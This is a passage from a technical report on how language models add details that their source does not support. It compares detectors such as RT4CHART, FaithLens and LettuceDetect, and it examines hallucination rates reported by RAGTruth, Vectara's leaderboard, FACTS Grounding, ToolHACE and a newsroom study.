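The explanation from training examples has the strongest support. Wang and Ge varied the suspected cause, kept the test the same and counted invented facts, but they studied only hotel replies and one model. Madiraju also tested premises experimentally, but he measured whether models objected to what a user had told them, not whether they added details of their own. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues show why accuracy falls in long answers from memory, but nobody has shown that the same cause operates when the model is given a source.

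The evidence that rewards lead models to add details is mixed. The votes in Search Arena provide correlational evidence, and the tests of reward models gave conflicting results. The argument about guessing is valid, but whether it applies to details added to a correct answer depends on how raters behave. The clustering of errors at the end of answers, the attention pattern in Llama 3.1 and the features found by Xiong and colleagues are also correlational evidence.

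Of the possible causes, gaps in the source have the least evidence that they matter much, but they would be among the easiest to test. A researcher could give a model the same question with a complete tool output and with one field removed, then count how often the model makes up a value for the missing field.

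## How additions are detected against the source

Anyone with the help page can catch the 10% discount the model added by comparing the answer with the page. A *detector* does this automatically and marks an answer, claim or span as supported or unsupported. Most detectors compare the answer's claims with the source. Others measure how much the source affected the answer's wording, which can take less compute but is only indirect evidence of support.

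### Checking the answer claim by claim

Yu and colleagues built a detector called RT4CHART around a general language model, GPT-4o mini by default. The model splits the answer into claims, looks for evidence about each one in the source, and labels the claim entailed, contradicted or baseless. For the answer about the Standard plan, the result should look like this:

| Claim | Nearest evidence on the page | Label |
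|---|---|---|
| The plan costs £20 a month | "The Standard plan costs £20 a month" | Entailed |
| A customer who pays yearly gets 10% off | None | Baseless |

If the answer had given the price as £25, the same sentence on the page would have been evidence of a contradiction.

Errors can start when the model splits the answer into claims. If it drops a claim, no later step will check it. If it drops a qualifier, the later steps check the wrong claim, since "you may get 10% off" needs less support than "you get 10% off". Each claim also has to make sense on its own. Yu and colleagues give the splitting step only the answer, so that the source can't influence how the model words the claims. But if the answer is "It costs £20 a month" and only the question names the Standard plan, the claim could refer to any plan on a page that lists three. The later steps include the question, which may be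 enough to identify the plan.

To find evidence, RT4CHART cuts the source into overlapping chunks, by default 25 sentences long with 10 shared between neighbours, and compares every claim with every chunk. The help page fits in one chunk, but in a longer source the evidence for one claim may be spread over several. Yu and colleagues show this with their free-trial policy, cut into chunks of two sentences. No chunk contains both the rule about who can extend the trial and the sentence that sets the extension at seven days. Comparing the claim with each chunk therefore gives "baseless" every time, although the whole policy entails it.

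The software combines the chunk labels by a fixed rule in which one contradiction overrides all other labels, and one entailment overrides any number of "baseless" labels. This rule can also give the wrong result. Suppose the page lists a Team plan at £35, and a chunk starts just after the plan's name. The model might label "It costs £35 a month" as contradicting the Standard price, and that one wrong label would override the label from the chunk with the correct price.

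RT4CHART therefore checks each claim again using the whole source. If a chunk seemed to support or contradict the claim, the model is given that chunk as a pointer but must find the evidence again. In the free-trial example, this second check combines three sentences and changes the label to "entailed", while the invented priority email support remains baseless.

Some mistakes remain after both checks. Yu and colleagues report that RT4CHART can miss a change in certainty. For example, it might accept a statement that customers get a yearly discount when the source says only that such discounts "may be available". It also tends to flag faithful answers when the source contains repetition, contradictions or slightly different wordings of the same thing.

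RT4CHART flags a whole answer if it finds a single contradicted or baseless claim, however many other claims are correct. This makes false alarms more likely in longer answers. If it wrongly rejected 2% of supported claims, independently of each other, it would flag a faithful ten-claim answer 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

Finally, the detector has to show where the problem is. RT4CHART records which sentence each claim came from and often marks the whole sentence. The discount answer is a single sentence of 60 characters, and the unsupported clause, "and you get 10% off if you pay yearly", takes up 37 of them. Marking the whole sentence would flag the correct price along with the discount.

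### How well RT4CHART performs

Researchers usually describe a detector's performance by its precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of flagged answers that really contain an error, and *recall* is the share of answers with an error that the detector flags:

precision = correct flags / all flags

recall = correct flags / all answers with an error

Neither precision nor recall is very informative alone. For example, a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. *F1* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

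Precision also depends on how common errors are. Take a detector that flags 90% of faulty answers and 10% of sound ones. If half of all answers are faulty, its precision is 90%. If only 5% are faulty, its precision is 32%, so most of the answers it flags are sound. A company whose chatbot rarely invents anything should expect a larger share of its flags to be false alarms than a published precision suggests.

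Yu and colleagues tested RT4CHART on 408 RAGTruth answers that other researchers had re-annotated and 2,675 that Yu's team had re-annotated itself. They compared it with several detectors, including Vectara's commercial checker, which gives each answer one consistency score, and LettuceDetect, which labels individual tokens. They also compared it with SelfCheckGPT, which has a model answer the question again several times and checks whether the new answers support the original. A model that invented the same detail every time would therefore pass SelfCheckGPT's check.

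| Detector | Precision, 408 answers | Recall, 408 answers | Precision, 2,675 answers | Recall, 2,675 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 84.5% | 71.8% | 78.1% | 92.0% |
| Vectara | 100% | 26.9% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| LettuceDetect | 92.1% | 23.3% | 90.7% | 54.5% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 84.3% | 14.3% | 100% | 16.7% |

On the 408 answers, RT4CHART's F1 was 77.6%, compared with 42.4% for Vectara, the next best. The gap is partly due to Vectara's threshold. Vectara had perfect precision but low recall, so it could probably have flagged many more answers before false alarms became a problem.

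A fairer comparison uses the same language model with a single prompt. GPT-4o mini, asked directly for the unsupported spans, reached an F1 of 72.7% for whole answers, five points below the full procedure. Its F1 for locating those spans, measured by overlapping characters, was 8.1%, compared with 40.4% for RT4CHART. Splitting an answer into claims therefore seems to help much more with locating errors than with detecting that an answer contains one.

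The second check, on the whole source, raised F1 from 74.0% to 77.6% on the 408 answers but made no overall difference on the larger set. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7, a stronger open-weight model, raised recall to 98% and 99% on the two sets. On the larger set, precision fell to 66%, so about a third of its flags were false according to the labels.

Those labels may favor this kind of detector, because a language model chose which of the 2,675 answers the researchers would review again. Errors that language models notice easily are probably over-represented among those the researchers added to the labels. This is less of a problem for the 408 answers, since other people annotated them. Checking an answer with GPT-4o mini cost about one cent, so a company can afford to repeat the test whenever it changes its prompt or model.

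### A small model trained to check claims

Using a general model to check every claim in every answer can be expensive. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters for this one job. It takes a document and a claim, and produces reasoning, an explanation for the user and a label of "faithful" or "hallucinated". A claim counts as faithful if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document. The invented discount and a wrong price of £25 would therefore both be labelled "hallucinated", and the user could tell which kind of error it was only from the explanation.

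The training data came from public collections of labeled claims. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, wrote the explanations. Si and colleagues discarded an example if DeepSeek had reached the wrong label or its explanation didn't make the right label easier to predict. They also removed examples that didn't help with a varied set of test cases. The filtering reduced 52,000 examples to 28,000.

After fine-tuning on these, they used reinforcement learning with one reward for the correct label and another for a useful explanation. An explanation counted as useful if it led an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model to the correct label. This is a clever way to score free text automatically, but an explanation that only stated the correct label might also earn the reward. When people compared 120 of the explanations with GPT-4o's, they found FaithLens's more informative in 47% of cases and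 less informative in 12%. They preferred GPT-4o's for readability slightly more often.

Si and colleagues tested the model on 12 sets of claims, using the average of the F1 for faithful claims and the F1 for hallucinated ones:

| Model | Average over 12 sets | RAGTruth claims | Cost of checking 1,200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | 86.8 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 89.2 | $15.30 |
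| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | 89.1 | $11.40 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 81.8 | $7.30 |

FaithLens and GPT-5.2, a leading general model at the time, are effectively tied on average. On the RAGTruth claims, which are closest to the discount example, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 both did better than FaithLens. MiniCheck, an older specialised model, also scored 86.9 there. The advantage of FaithLens is mainly its cost, which is less than a hundredth of GPT-5.2's.

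The researchers also had GPT-4.1 split the claims into smaller facts before checking them. FaithLens improved by 0.2 points and GPT-5.2 got 0.2 points worse, which suggests that splitting claims further helps little. This doesn't mean that a developer can skip the splitting step in RT4CHART, which starts from a whole answer, because the claims in these tests were already separate.

### General models as judges, and models that label tokens

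The simplest way to detect additions is to give a general model the source and the answer and prompt it to find anything unsupported. Niu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4-turbo when they published RAGTruth in 2024. On question answering, it had 90.6% recall but only 33.2% precision, so about two in three of its detections were false. GPT-3.5 did worse, with 84.4% recall and 18.8% precision.

GPT-4-turbo flagged every faulty restaurant description, with a precision of 64.3%. Flagging every description would have worked about as well, since annotators had found errors in 69% of the descriptions in the whole corpus.

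Niu and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on the rest of the corpus. On question answering, the much smaller model had 61.6% precision and 76.3% recall. It also located the errors better than GPT-4-turbo. Measured by overlapping characters, it had 55.8% precision and 60.8% recall, compared with 23.7% and 52.0% for GPT-4-turbo. The detectors found more of the evident errors than of the subtle ones.

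These results are now mainly of historical interest, and the original labels make GPT-4-turbo look worse than it was. Yu and colleagues later found many errors that the first annotators had missed, so some of the GPT-4-turbo detections counted as false alarms were probably correct. The fine-tuned model had an advantage because the same annotators had labeled both its training data and the test data.

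LettuceDetect works with the same data but uses ModernBERT, a small network that takes in the source, question and answer together and labels every token of the answer instead of writing text. Software then joins neighbouring tokens labelled "unsupported" into spans. In principle, such a detector can mark the discount without marking the price, which RT4CHART often can't do. But it doesn't explain its labels, so a user who doubts one has to search the source.

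In the tests by Yu and colleagues, LettuceDetect marked much less text than RT4CHART, but a larger share of what it marked was correct. On the larger set, its span-level precision was 72.7% and its recall 29.4%, compared with 39.9% and 58.6% for RT4CHART. For example, LettuceDetect marked nothing in the answer that changed "the easiest place to enter Syria" to "a common route to Syria". It was trained on RAGTruth's original annotations, which also left that phrase unmarked. A detector trained on incomplete labels may well learn to miss the same kinds of errors as its annotators.

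### Detecting additions to tool output

The ToolHACE dataset allows a direct comparison of these designs on additions, which its authors call overgeneration. Ivanov and colleagues gave general models a prompt with definitions of the error types, and also tested smaller models trained on different data. These are F1 scores for locating the added words:

| Detector | Training data for this task | Span F1, overgeneration |
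|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 68.87 |
| Kimi 2.6 | None | 73.84 |
| ModernBERT-large (LettuceDetect) | RAGTruth | 55.15 |
| ModernBERT-large | ToolHACE | 63.98 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | RAGTruth | 54.79 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | ToolHACE | 83.45 |

Training on RAGTruth evidently transfers poorly to tool output. Training on ToolHACE instead raised Qwen3.5-2B's score by almost 29 points, enough for this very small model to beat both general models, GPT-4o and Kimi. ModernBERT-large was also trained on ToolHACE but still scored below GPT-4o, so the right training data isn't sufficient by itself. Adding worked examples to the prompt barely changed GPT-4o's score and lowered Kimi's to 70.58.

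These scores don't show what share of additions each detector found. Ivanov and colleagues calculated them only on faulty answers for which the detector had named the right type of error, so an addition it missed completely doesn't lower its score. They also required the overlap between the marked text and the correct span to be at least three quarters of all the text the two covered together.

The discount answer shows how strict this is. Suppose the correct span is "and you get 10% off if you pay yearly", and count in characters:

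| Text the detector marks | Shared text / text covered by either | Counts as correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "you get 10% off if you pay yearly" | 33/37 = 0.89 | Yes |
| "10% off if you pay yearly" | 25/37 = 0.68 | No |
| The whole sentence | 37/60 = 0.62 | No |

All three would lead a reader to the discount. Careful people also disagree about where such a span starts, so the score partly measures how well a detector has learned one dataset's labeling conventions.

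Qwen3.5-2B trained on ToolHACE detected overgeneration in whole answers with an F1 of 96.41, compared with 68.89 for GPT-4o. Some of the data is artificial, so a score this high suggests the model may have learned patterns in how the researchers made the examples.

Answers with additions were longer, which gave detectors one such shortcut, but Ivanov and colleagues had already removed it by also pairing the same answers with tool output that supported them. Because the answer is identical in both cases, its length can't distinguish them, and a detector has to use the tool output to get both right.

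The "missing tool" class had another shortcut, since 99% of its examples ended with an offer beginning "Would you like". The researchers reworded these offers and added similar ones to correct examples, along with tools that could carry them out. Other traces of the editing may remain. The best test of whether they matter would be a separate score on answers that models wrote in the ordinary way.

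### Comparing probabilities with and without the source

A detector doesn't have to judge meaning at all. It can instead use the difference that the context makes to each token's log-probability, which should be larger in sentences that rest on the source. For a sentence of n tokens in an answer to question q, with context c, the average difference is:

gap = (1/n) × Σₜ [log P(aₜ | c, q, a₁ … aₜ₋₁) − log P(aₜ | q, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)]

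The model computes how probable the sentence's existing tokens are, once with the context in the prompt and once without, and generates no new text. The differences are summed over the tokens, and a low total is a warning sign that the context may not support the sentence.

Suppose that the answer had been two sentences, "It costs £20 a month" and "You get 10% off if you pay yearly". The probabilities below are invented for illustration:

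| Token | Probability with the page | Probability without it | Difference in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20" in the price | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.94 |
| "10" in the discount | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.06 |

If all the other tokens were equally likely with and without the page, the gap would be 2.94/6, or 0.49, for the price sentence and about −0.01 for the discount sentence. Any threshold between those values would detect the addition. But the model put both claims in one sentence of 16 tokens, whose gap is (2.94 − 0.06)/16, or 0.18, so the price's large gap would partly mask the discount's small one.

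Researchers had already used this comparison to score whole summaries and answers. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, tested how well it identifies individual unsupported sentences. The test used six open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, none of which had written the answers. A company can therefore check a commercial chat model's answers without access to that model's weights.

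Results are given as *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported sentence is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On RAGTruth, the six models scored between 0.717 and 0.745. Scoring sentences by their length gave about 0.55, and scoring them by their average predictability with the source present gave 0.60 to 0.67. Scoring each sentence separately worked better than giving every sentence the score of its whole answer (0.745 against 0.690 for the largest model).

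Bouke compared the method with trained checkers and with a language model of 14 billion parameters that judged each sentence. TofuEval contains summaries of meetings, and RAGBench contains short answers to factual questions:

| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, 14-billion-parameter model | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Language model as judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

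The gap performs worst on RAGBench. Bouke's explanation is that a model can often answer a factual question correctly from memory, so removing the passage makes little difference and a supported sentence looks unsupported. The detector might likewise flag "Customers can cancel at any time" even though the help page states it outright, because the policy is so common that a model would assign the sentence a high probability without the page.

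Memory may not be the whole explanation, because the judge also did worst on RAGBench. Its sources are long, and Bouke had to truncate about a quarter of them, which could have removed the evidence for some sentences. Question answering itself is not the problem, since a version of the method with extra features and a small trained classifier scored 0.800 on RAGTruth's questions, where the answers are longer and draw more heavily on the passages.

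The score can also miss an invented detail that suits the topic. A page about subscriptions makes any mention of yearly discounts more likely than it would be without the page, so an invented discount could have a fairly large gap. The score can't distinguish additions from contradictions either. Bouke's extended version detected both about equally well, with an AUC of 0.770 for baseless information and 0.777 for evident conflicts.

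The method's main attraction is supposed to be that it takes little computation. With the smallest model, it needed about one forty-seventh of the judge's computation per sentence. But MiniCheck needed only about 1.7 times as much computation as that small model, and its AUC was 0.831, compared with 0.717 for the small model. A developer who can use a trained checker should probably do so. The method makes more sense where no suitable checker exists, for example in a specialised field or an unusual language, though Bouke tested only English.

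A variation can also suggest which passage supports a sentence by removing one chunk of the source at a time and picking the chunk whose removal makes the sentence least likely. Three people assessed its choices for 120 supported sentences and judged that the chunk fully supported the sentence in 58% of cases and at least partly supported it in 82.5%. But if two chunks both gave the price of the Standard plan, removing either one would have little effect because the other would still be there.

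### Using the model's internal features

A detector called RAGLens uses the features that Xiong and colleagues found inside Llama models. It scores each answer by adding up a separate contribution from each selected feature, so a user can see which features raised the score and at which words they were active. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B was active on "at the age of 34" in an answer whose source didn't mention an age, and on "released in August" where the source gave no release date. Given 24 such cases, GPT-5 described the feature as "unsupported numeric/time specifics". Another feature was active on words that the source supported, and it lowered the score.

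A feature like the one for unsupported numbers might well respond to "10% off". The features seem to contain information that the model doesn't use when someone simply asks it for a verdict. When Xiong and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B whether RAGTruth answers were faithful, its AUC was 0.48, no better than guessing. RAGLens, using features from the same model, reached 0.88. (The AUC of 0.84 that they report elsewhere is for answers that Llama 2 7B itself had written.)

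RAGLens still has to be trained on labelled errors, and what it learns depends on the task. The version trained on question answering scored 0.88 on other questions, 0.71 on news summaries and 0.66 on restaurant descriptions. Training on restaurant descriptions gave only 0.54 on summaries. A company would need labelled examples from its own help desk to use RAGLens there. It would also need an open-weight model with a trained sparse autoencoder, though that model can check answers written by a different model.

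Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, trace where each part of an answer came from. They work backwards through the network from each token and divide the credit for it among the earlier tokens, both in the source and in the answer so far. To link two fragments, they use only the words that carry meaning. They average the credit that each such word in the earlier fragment receives from those in the later one, and take the highest average. In their examples, unsupported fragments depend more on the answer's earlier words and less on the source. The unsupported discount, "and you get 10% off", would then depend mainly on "It costs £20 a month" and hardly at all on the page.

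A small trained model takes each fragment, together with the passages that contributed most to it, and classifies whether they agree. The system flags the answer if the share of suspicious fragments is above a chosen threshold. On RAGTruth's question answering, Hu and colleagues report 73.6% precision and 79.8% recall for answers by Llama 2 7B, and 78.5% precision and 85.5% recall for Llama 2 13B. They acknowledge that tracing every token this way is slow.

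It isn't clear what these percentages measure. When the paper discusses the threshold, it calculates recall over *correct* answers, so a more lenient threshold raises recall. If the main results do the same, 79.8% is the share of correct answers that the system accepted, and the share of incorrect answers that it caught could be higher or lower.

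## How often models add unsupported details

Researchers usually report the response-level rate, which is the share of answers with at least one marked error. Under this measure, an answer with one invented detail counts the same as one with six. Researchers can also report the number of marked spans per hundred words, or the share of claims that the source doesn't support.

Suppose the company behind the Standard plan checks 100 answers to the question about its price. All of them begin "It costs £20 a month", and five add the 10% discount. The company then changes its prompt so that every answer also includes the other two facts on the help page: "The plan includes three users, and you can cancel at any time." The same five customers still read about a discount that doesn't exist, but two of the three measures improve:

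| Measure | Original answers | With two more supported facts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with an addition | 5% | 5% |
| Additions per 100 words | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| Share of claims that are unsupported | 4.8% | 1.6% |

The extra facts lowered the proportion of errors without removing any. A company that wants to know how many customers will read something unsupported should therefore use the response-level rate.

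### The effect of length

The response-level rate also has a weakness, because it rises with answer length. If each sentence independently has a 2% chance of containing an addition, about 18% of ten-sentence answers and 45% of 30-sentence answers will contain at least one.

In RAGTruth, Llama 2 7B's answers to questions contained errors more often than Mistral 7B's largely because they were longer. Annotators found errors in 51.6% of Llama's answers and 38.2% of Mistral's, but both models had 0.59 marked spans per 100 words. Going by the published totals, Llama's answers averaged about 170 words and Mistral's about 100.

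Real errors aren't independent, though. Niu and colleagues counted 1,010 marked spans in Llama 2 7B's 989 answers. If these had been scattered at random, about 64% of the answers would have contained at least one, but only 52% did. The errors were clustered in fewer answers, perhaps because some questions were harder than others. When this happens, a calculation that assumes independence overstates how many answers contain an error.

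### RAGTruth's rates for older models

RAGTruth is still useful because people marked the errors and all six models answered the same 989 questions. These are the shares of answers with at least one marked error, for questions and for the corpus's two other tasks:

| Model | Questions | Restaurant descriptions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.9% | 28.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.6% | 26.3% | 5.7% |
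| Llama 2 70B | 32.4% | 83.5% | 22.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.2% | 92.7% | 65.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.3% | 95.2% | 31.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.6% | 86.0% | 46.0% |

The rates include contradictions as well as baseless information, which was more common, especially in answers to questions. They also include details that may be true. But later annotators found many errors that the first annotators missed, so the real rates were probably higher.

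The models date from 2023, so the table is out of date, and Llama 2 70B ran in a compressed form, which may have made it slightly worse. The table still shows that a model's error rate means very little without the task. GPT-4 made errors in about one answer in 20 when answering questions and in more than one in four when describing restaurants. Mistral 7B made errors slightly less often than Llama 2 13B on questions, but about twice as often on news summaries.

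The ranking of models can also depend on whether one counts marked spans or the answers that contain them. Niu and colleagues write that GPT-4 had the lowest frequency of hallucination. Over all three tasks, it had fewer marked spans than GPT-3.5 (485 against 533), but slightly more of its answers contained one (406 against 401). Mistral 7B had the most answers with a marked span, while Llama 2 13B had the most marked spans.

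Another of the paper's findings also depends on the unit of measurement. The paper reports that models did no worse on recent news than on older news, which is true of the share of summaries with an error (27.6% for recent news and 30.9% for older articles). But the summaries of recent news were shorter, averaging 89 words instead of 124. Per 100 words, models did slightly worse on recent news, with about 0.36 marked spans compared with 0.32 for older articles.

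### Vectara's leaderboard

The best-known rates for newer models come from Vectara, a company that sells software for retrieval-augmented generation. Vectara asks each model to summarise each article in a set using only information in the article, without inferring or using its internal knowledge. The prompt also limits the summary to 20% of the article's length and includes a sentence for the model to use if it can't summarise the text.

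Vectara's own detector, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published figure is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, so it is a response-level rate.

The original leaderboard used 1,000 articles. By late 2025, the leading models had similar scores near the top, and Vectara replaced the articles with more than 7,700 new ones, some as long as 32,000 tokens. The new articles cover subjects such as law, medicine, finance and sport, and Vectara rates about half of them as high complexity. Its example of an easy text is a personal essay about panic attacks, and its example of a hard one is a manual's account of how a chip's pins determine its boot settings.

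Rates on the new articles are much higher than on the old ones. Vectara chose the new set to be harder, so the increase doesn't mean that the models got worse, and rates from the two versions of the leaderboard aren't comparable.

When the new version launched in November 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM had slightly higher rates. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%, and five other well-known models were above 10%: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1.

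These figures are a year old and cover no model released since. Later figures are available second-hand but are hard to trust. The claim-checking site Lenz cites a blog post from March 2026 that puts Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about 3% on Vectara's leaderboard and GPT-5.2 at 8% to 12%. The post describes the documents as short, which fits the old articles better than the new ones. It also gives ranges, whereas the leaderboard calculates one rate per model. The post may combine results from both versions of the leaderboard.

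#### Whether reasoning models do worse

The six models with rates above 10% are all reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer. This pattern is not enough to show that reasoning causes the errors. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, differ in size, age and training as well as in how much they reason.

Two DeepSeek models allow a closer comparison. The reasoning model R1 was above 10%, while V3.2 was near the top of the ranking. But V3.2 is also newer, so it may have improved for other reasons. A proper test would be to run one model on the same articles with its reasoning switched on and then off.

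Length could explain part of the difference if reasoning models write longer summaries. For length alone to explain the gap between Flash-Lite's 3.3% and Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6%, at a constant error rate per sentence, Gemini 3 Pro's summaries would have to be more than four times as long. That seems unlikely, since the prompt asks for a concise summary. The leaderboard lists each model's average summary length, so readers can check.

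The same effect may help explain why Vectara found higher rates for longer articles. The prompt allows 100 words for a 500-word article and 2,000 for a 10,000-word one, so the summary of a longer article has more room for errors. The page doesn't separate the effect of summary length from the difficulty of reading a long text.

#### Refusals and types of error

Vectara calculates each model's rate only from the articles that the model summarised. If a model makes errors in 3% of its summaries of 900 easy articles and 30% of its summaries of 100 hard ones, its rate is 5.7%. If it refuses all the hard articles, its rate drops to 3%, although its summaries of the easy ones are no more accurate. Vectara therefore also publishes an answer rate, and its list of the top 25 models at launch included only those that had summarised at least 95% of the articles.

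The leaderboard is less informative about unsupported additions. HHEM gives each summary a single score, which doesn't distinguish invented details from contradictions. HHEM also misses errors, as tests of a Vectara detector on human-marked answers have shown. Because the leaderboard uses summaries rather than answers to questions, it can't measure how often a model answers correctly and then adds an unsupported detail.

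Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, describe a second Vectara leaderboard that does include question answering. They built it because existing detectors had weaknesses. A language model judges the answers using a pool of hallucinations that people had annotated. Including question answering should bring the ranking closer to the customer's question about a price, but the leaderboard still ranks models by hallucinations in general, which in their account include both unsupported information and contradictions.

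### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS benchmark has a part called Grounding, in which a model writes a long answer based on a supplied document, and other models judge whether the document supports it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) gives results for the second version of this test. A higher score is better here, unlike on Vectara's leaderboard. The table also includes the scores for factual questions that models answered from memory:

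| Model | Grounding | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% ± 2.0 | 63.2% ± 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% ± 2.1 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% ± 2.1 | 76.4% ± 1.8 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% ± 2.3 | 58.6% ± 2.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro answered far more questions correctly from memory than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but it was worse at keeping to supplied documents. It still ranked first in the overall benchmark, which averages these two scores with two others. A company that chose a help desk model by overall score would have picked Gemini 3 Pro, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at the task the company needed, answering from supplied documents.

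The two versions of the test produce very different scores. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects published scores, lists a preview release of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8%, apparently on the first version. That is 13.6 points higher than the final model's score on the second version. The preview may have differed a little from the final model, but most of the gap probably comes from the test, since Google changed the judge models.

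The scores can also be mistaken for rates per claim. Lenz cites a guide from the company Galileo AI in which the best model on the earlier test scored 83.6%. According to Lenz, the guide concludes that "one in five to one in four factual claims fails verification". But the score is the share of whole answers that passed, so 16.4% of answers failed, or about one in six. If a typical answer made ten claims and errors were independent, a failure rate of about 1.8% per claim would produce that score.

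A failed answer may contain a contradiction, an unsupported addition or both, and the published scores don't distinguish them. GPT-5's score of 69.6% means that about 30% of its answers failed, but some of those may contain only contradictions. The scores also come from long answers about long documents, so the rate of unsupported details may be very different when a customer asks about a price and needs only a one-sentence answer.

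### A reporter's questions about TikTok

Leaderboards test models with prompts and settings that most users never see. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested three products as a journalist would use them. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They asked five questions, from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a specific one about testimony and data in particular court cases.

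Each product answered with 10, 100 and 300 documents available, except ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100. That gave 40 answers, and one of the researchers checked them sentence by sentence. Twelve answers (30%) contained at least one error:

| Product | Answers | Faulty answers | Errors per faulty answer | Errors per answer overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with GPT-5 | 10 | 4 (40%) | 1.5 | 0.6 |
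| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 6 (40%) | 4 | 1.6 |
| NotebookLM | 15 | 2 (13%) | 3 | 0.4 |

The paper's results section swaps the table's counts for ChatGPT and Gemini, but ChatGPT was the product with ten answers. The totals also fit the table better, since its counts add up to 36 errors and the five rated "alarming" are 14% of 36, as the paper reports.

ChatGPT and Gemini each had at least one error in 40% of their answers, but Gemini made almost three times as many errors per answer because its errors were clustered in the same answers. This difference would matter to a journalist who plans to check every sentence, but not to one who wants to know how often an answer is safe to use unchecked.

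#### What the errors were

The errors were mostly confident descriptions that had no basis in the documents, such as calling an article "written for a general audience" or a court filing "intended for legal practitioners". These are unsupported additions in the strict sense, since the documents neither state nor rule them out. The products rarely invented specifics such as a discount, a name or a number, though some answers contained made-up quotations and one expanded an acronym wrongly.

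The other common fault was dropping an attribution. A senator had given an opinion about TikTok's dangers at a hearing, and the answer presented it as fact. This also goes beyond the source, because a document can report an opinion without implying that it is true. The model makes this error by leaving out three or four words, such as "according to the senator", rather than by adding a detail.

Hagar and colleagues classed half of the errors as moderate and 14% as alarming. In one alarming case, ChatGPT described the proposed ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, a claim that does not appear in the document it cited. The rest were mild, meaning questionable superficial details added to otherwise correct information. The discount is closest in form to these mild errors, although a wrong price term would do more harm than a wrong guess about an article's audience.

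#### How far the difference between products goes

NotebookLM's rate was a third of the others'. Hagar and colleagues suggest that retrieval with explicit citations keeps it closer to the documents. This is possible, but ChatGPT used retrieval too, and the products run on different models, so the study can't separate the effect of citations from that of other differences.

The samples are also very small. With 2 faulty answers out of 15, NotebookLM's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 38%, and with 6 out of 15, Gemini's could be anywhere from 20% to 64%. If the two products were equally reliable, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in five.

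Even that calculation is generous, because it treats the answers as independent when each product got the same five questions again with different numbers of documents. ChatGPT and Gemini made errors every time they answered the specific question about court cases, which accounts for two of ChatGPT's four faulty answers and three of Gemini's six. The rates might have been quite different with another question in its place. The researchers call their findings "directional", and the study's examples are more useful than its percentages.

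### Errors in answers from tool output

Like RAGTruth, ToolHACE has a separate class for additions and includes naturally occurring model errors. Ivanov and colleagues collected these errors from four fairly small models: Llama 3.2 3B, two versions of Qwen3.5 with 2 and 4 billion parameters, and Gemma 4 26B. Model judges found 2,155 of the 9,163 usable answers faulty.

The paper gives each class's share of the faulty answers. If the base is the 9,163 answers, one can also estimate how common each fault was among all answers:

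| Main fault | Share of faulty answers | Estimated share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Undergeneration (omits something the question required) | 32.7% | 7.7% |
| Overgeneration (adds something unsupported) | 29.8% | 7.0% |
| Missing tool (refers to an action no tool can perform) | 23.3% | 5.5% |
| Answer mismatch (contradicts the tool output) | 14.2% | 3.3% |

About 7% of answers had an unsupported addition as their main fault, roughly twice as many as had a contradiction. Additions were also more common than contradictions in RAGTruth.

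The 7% is approximate, partly because the paper doesn't explicitly state the total number of answers behind it. GPT-4o also reviewed only 15% of the answers on which the two judges disagreed, and the rest never got a final verdict. If those unreviewed answers contain real errors, the true rate is higher than 7%. The rate is also higher if the researchers excluded them from the count, because the total would then be smaller than 9,163.

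Since each answer has only one label, an addition also goes uncounted if the judges filed the answer under another fault.

The boundary between two of the classes is a bigger problem. The judges' instructions put some invented facts under "missing tool", and the judges apparently saw the question, the tool output and the answer, but not the list of available tools, so they would have struggled to tell whether an action was possible. Counting both classes as additions gives 12.5% of answers, which overestimates invented details because it includes offers to book or send things.

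The judges' errors could make the 7% figure too high or too low, since no person checked these answers individually. The paper also combines the results of all four models. Gemma 4 26B is much larger than the others and may have made far fewer errors, in which case 7% would be a poor estimate for each of the four.

### Which comparisons between models are sound

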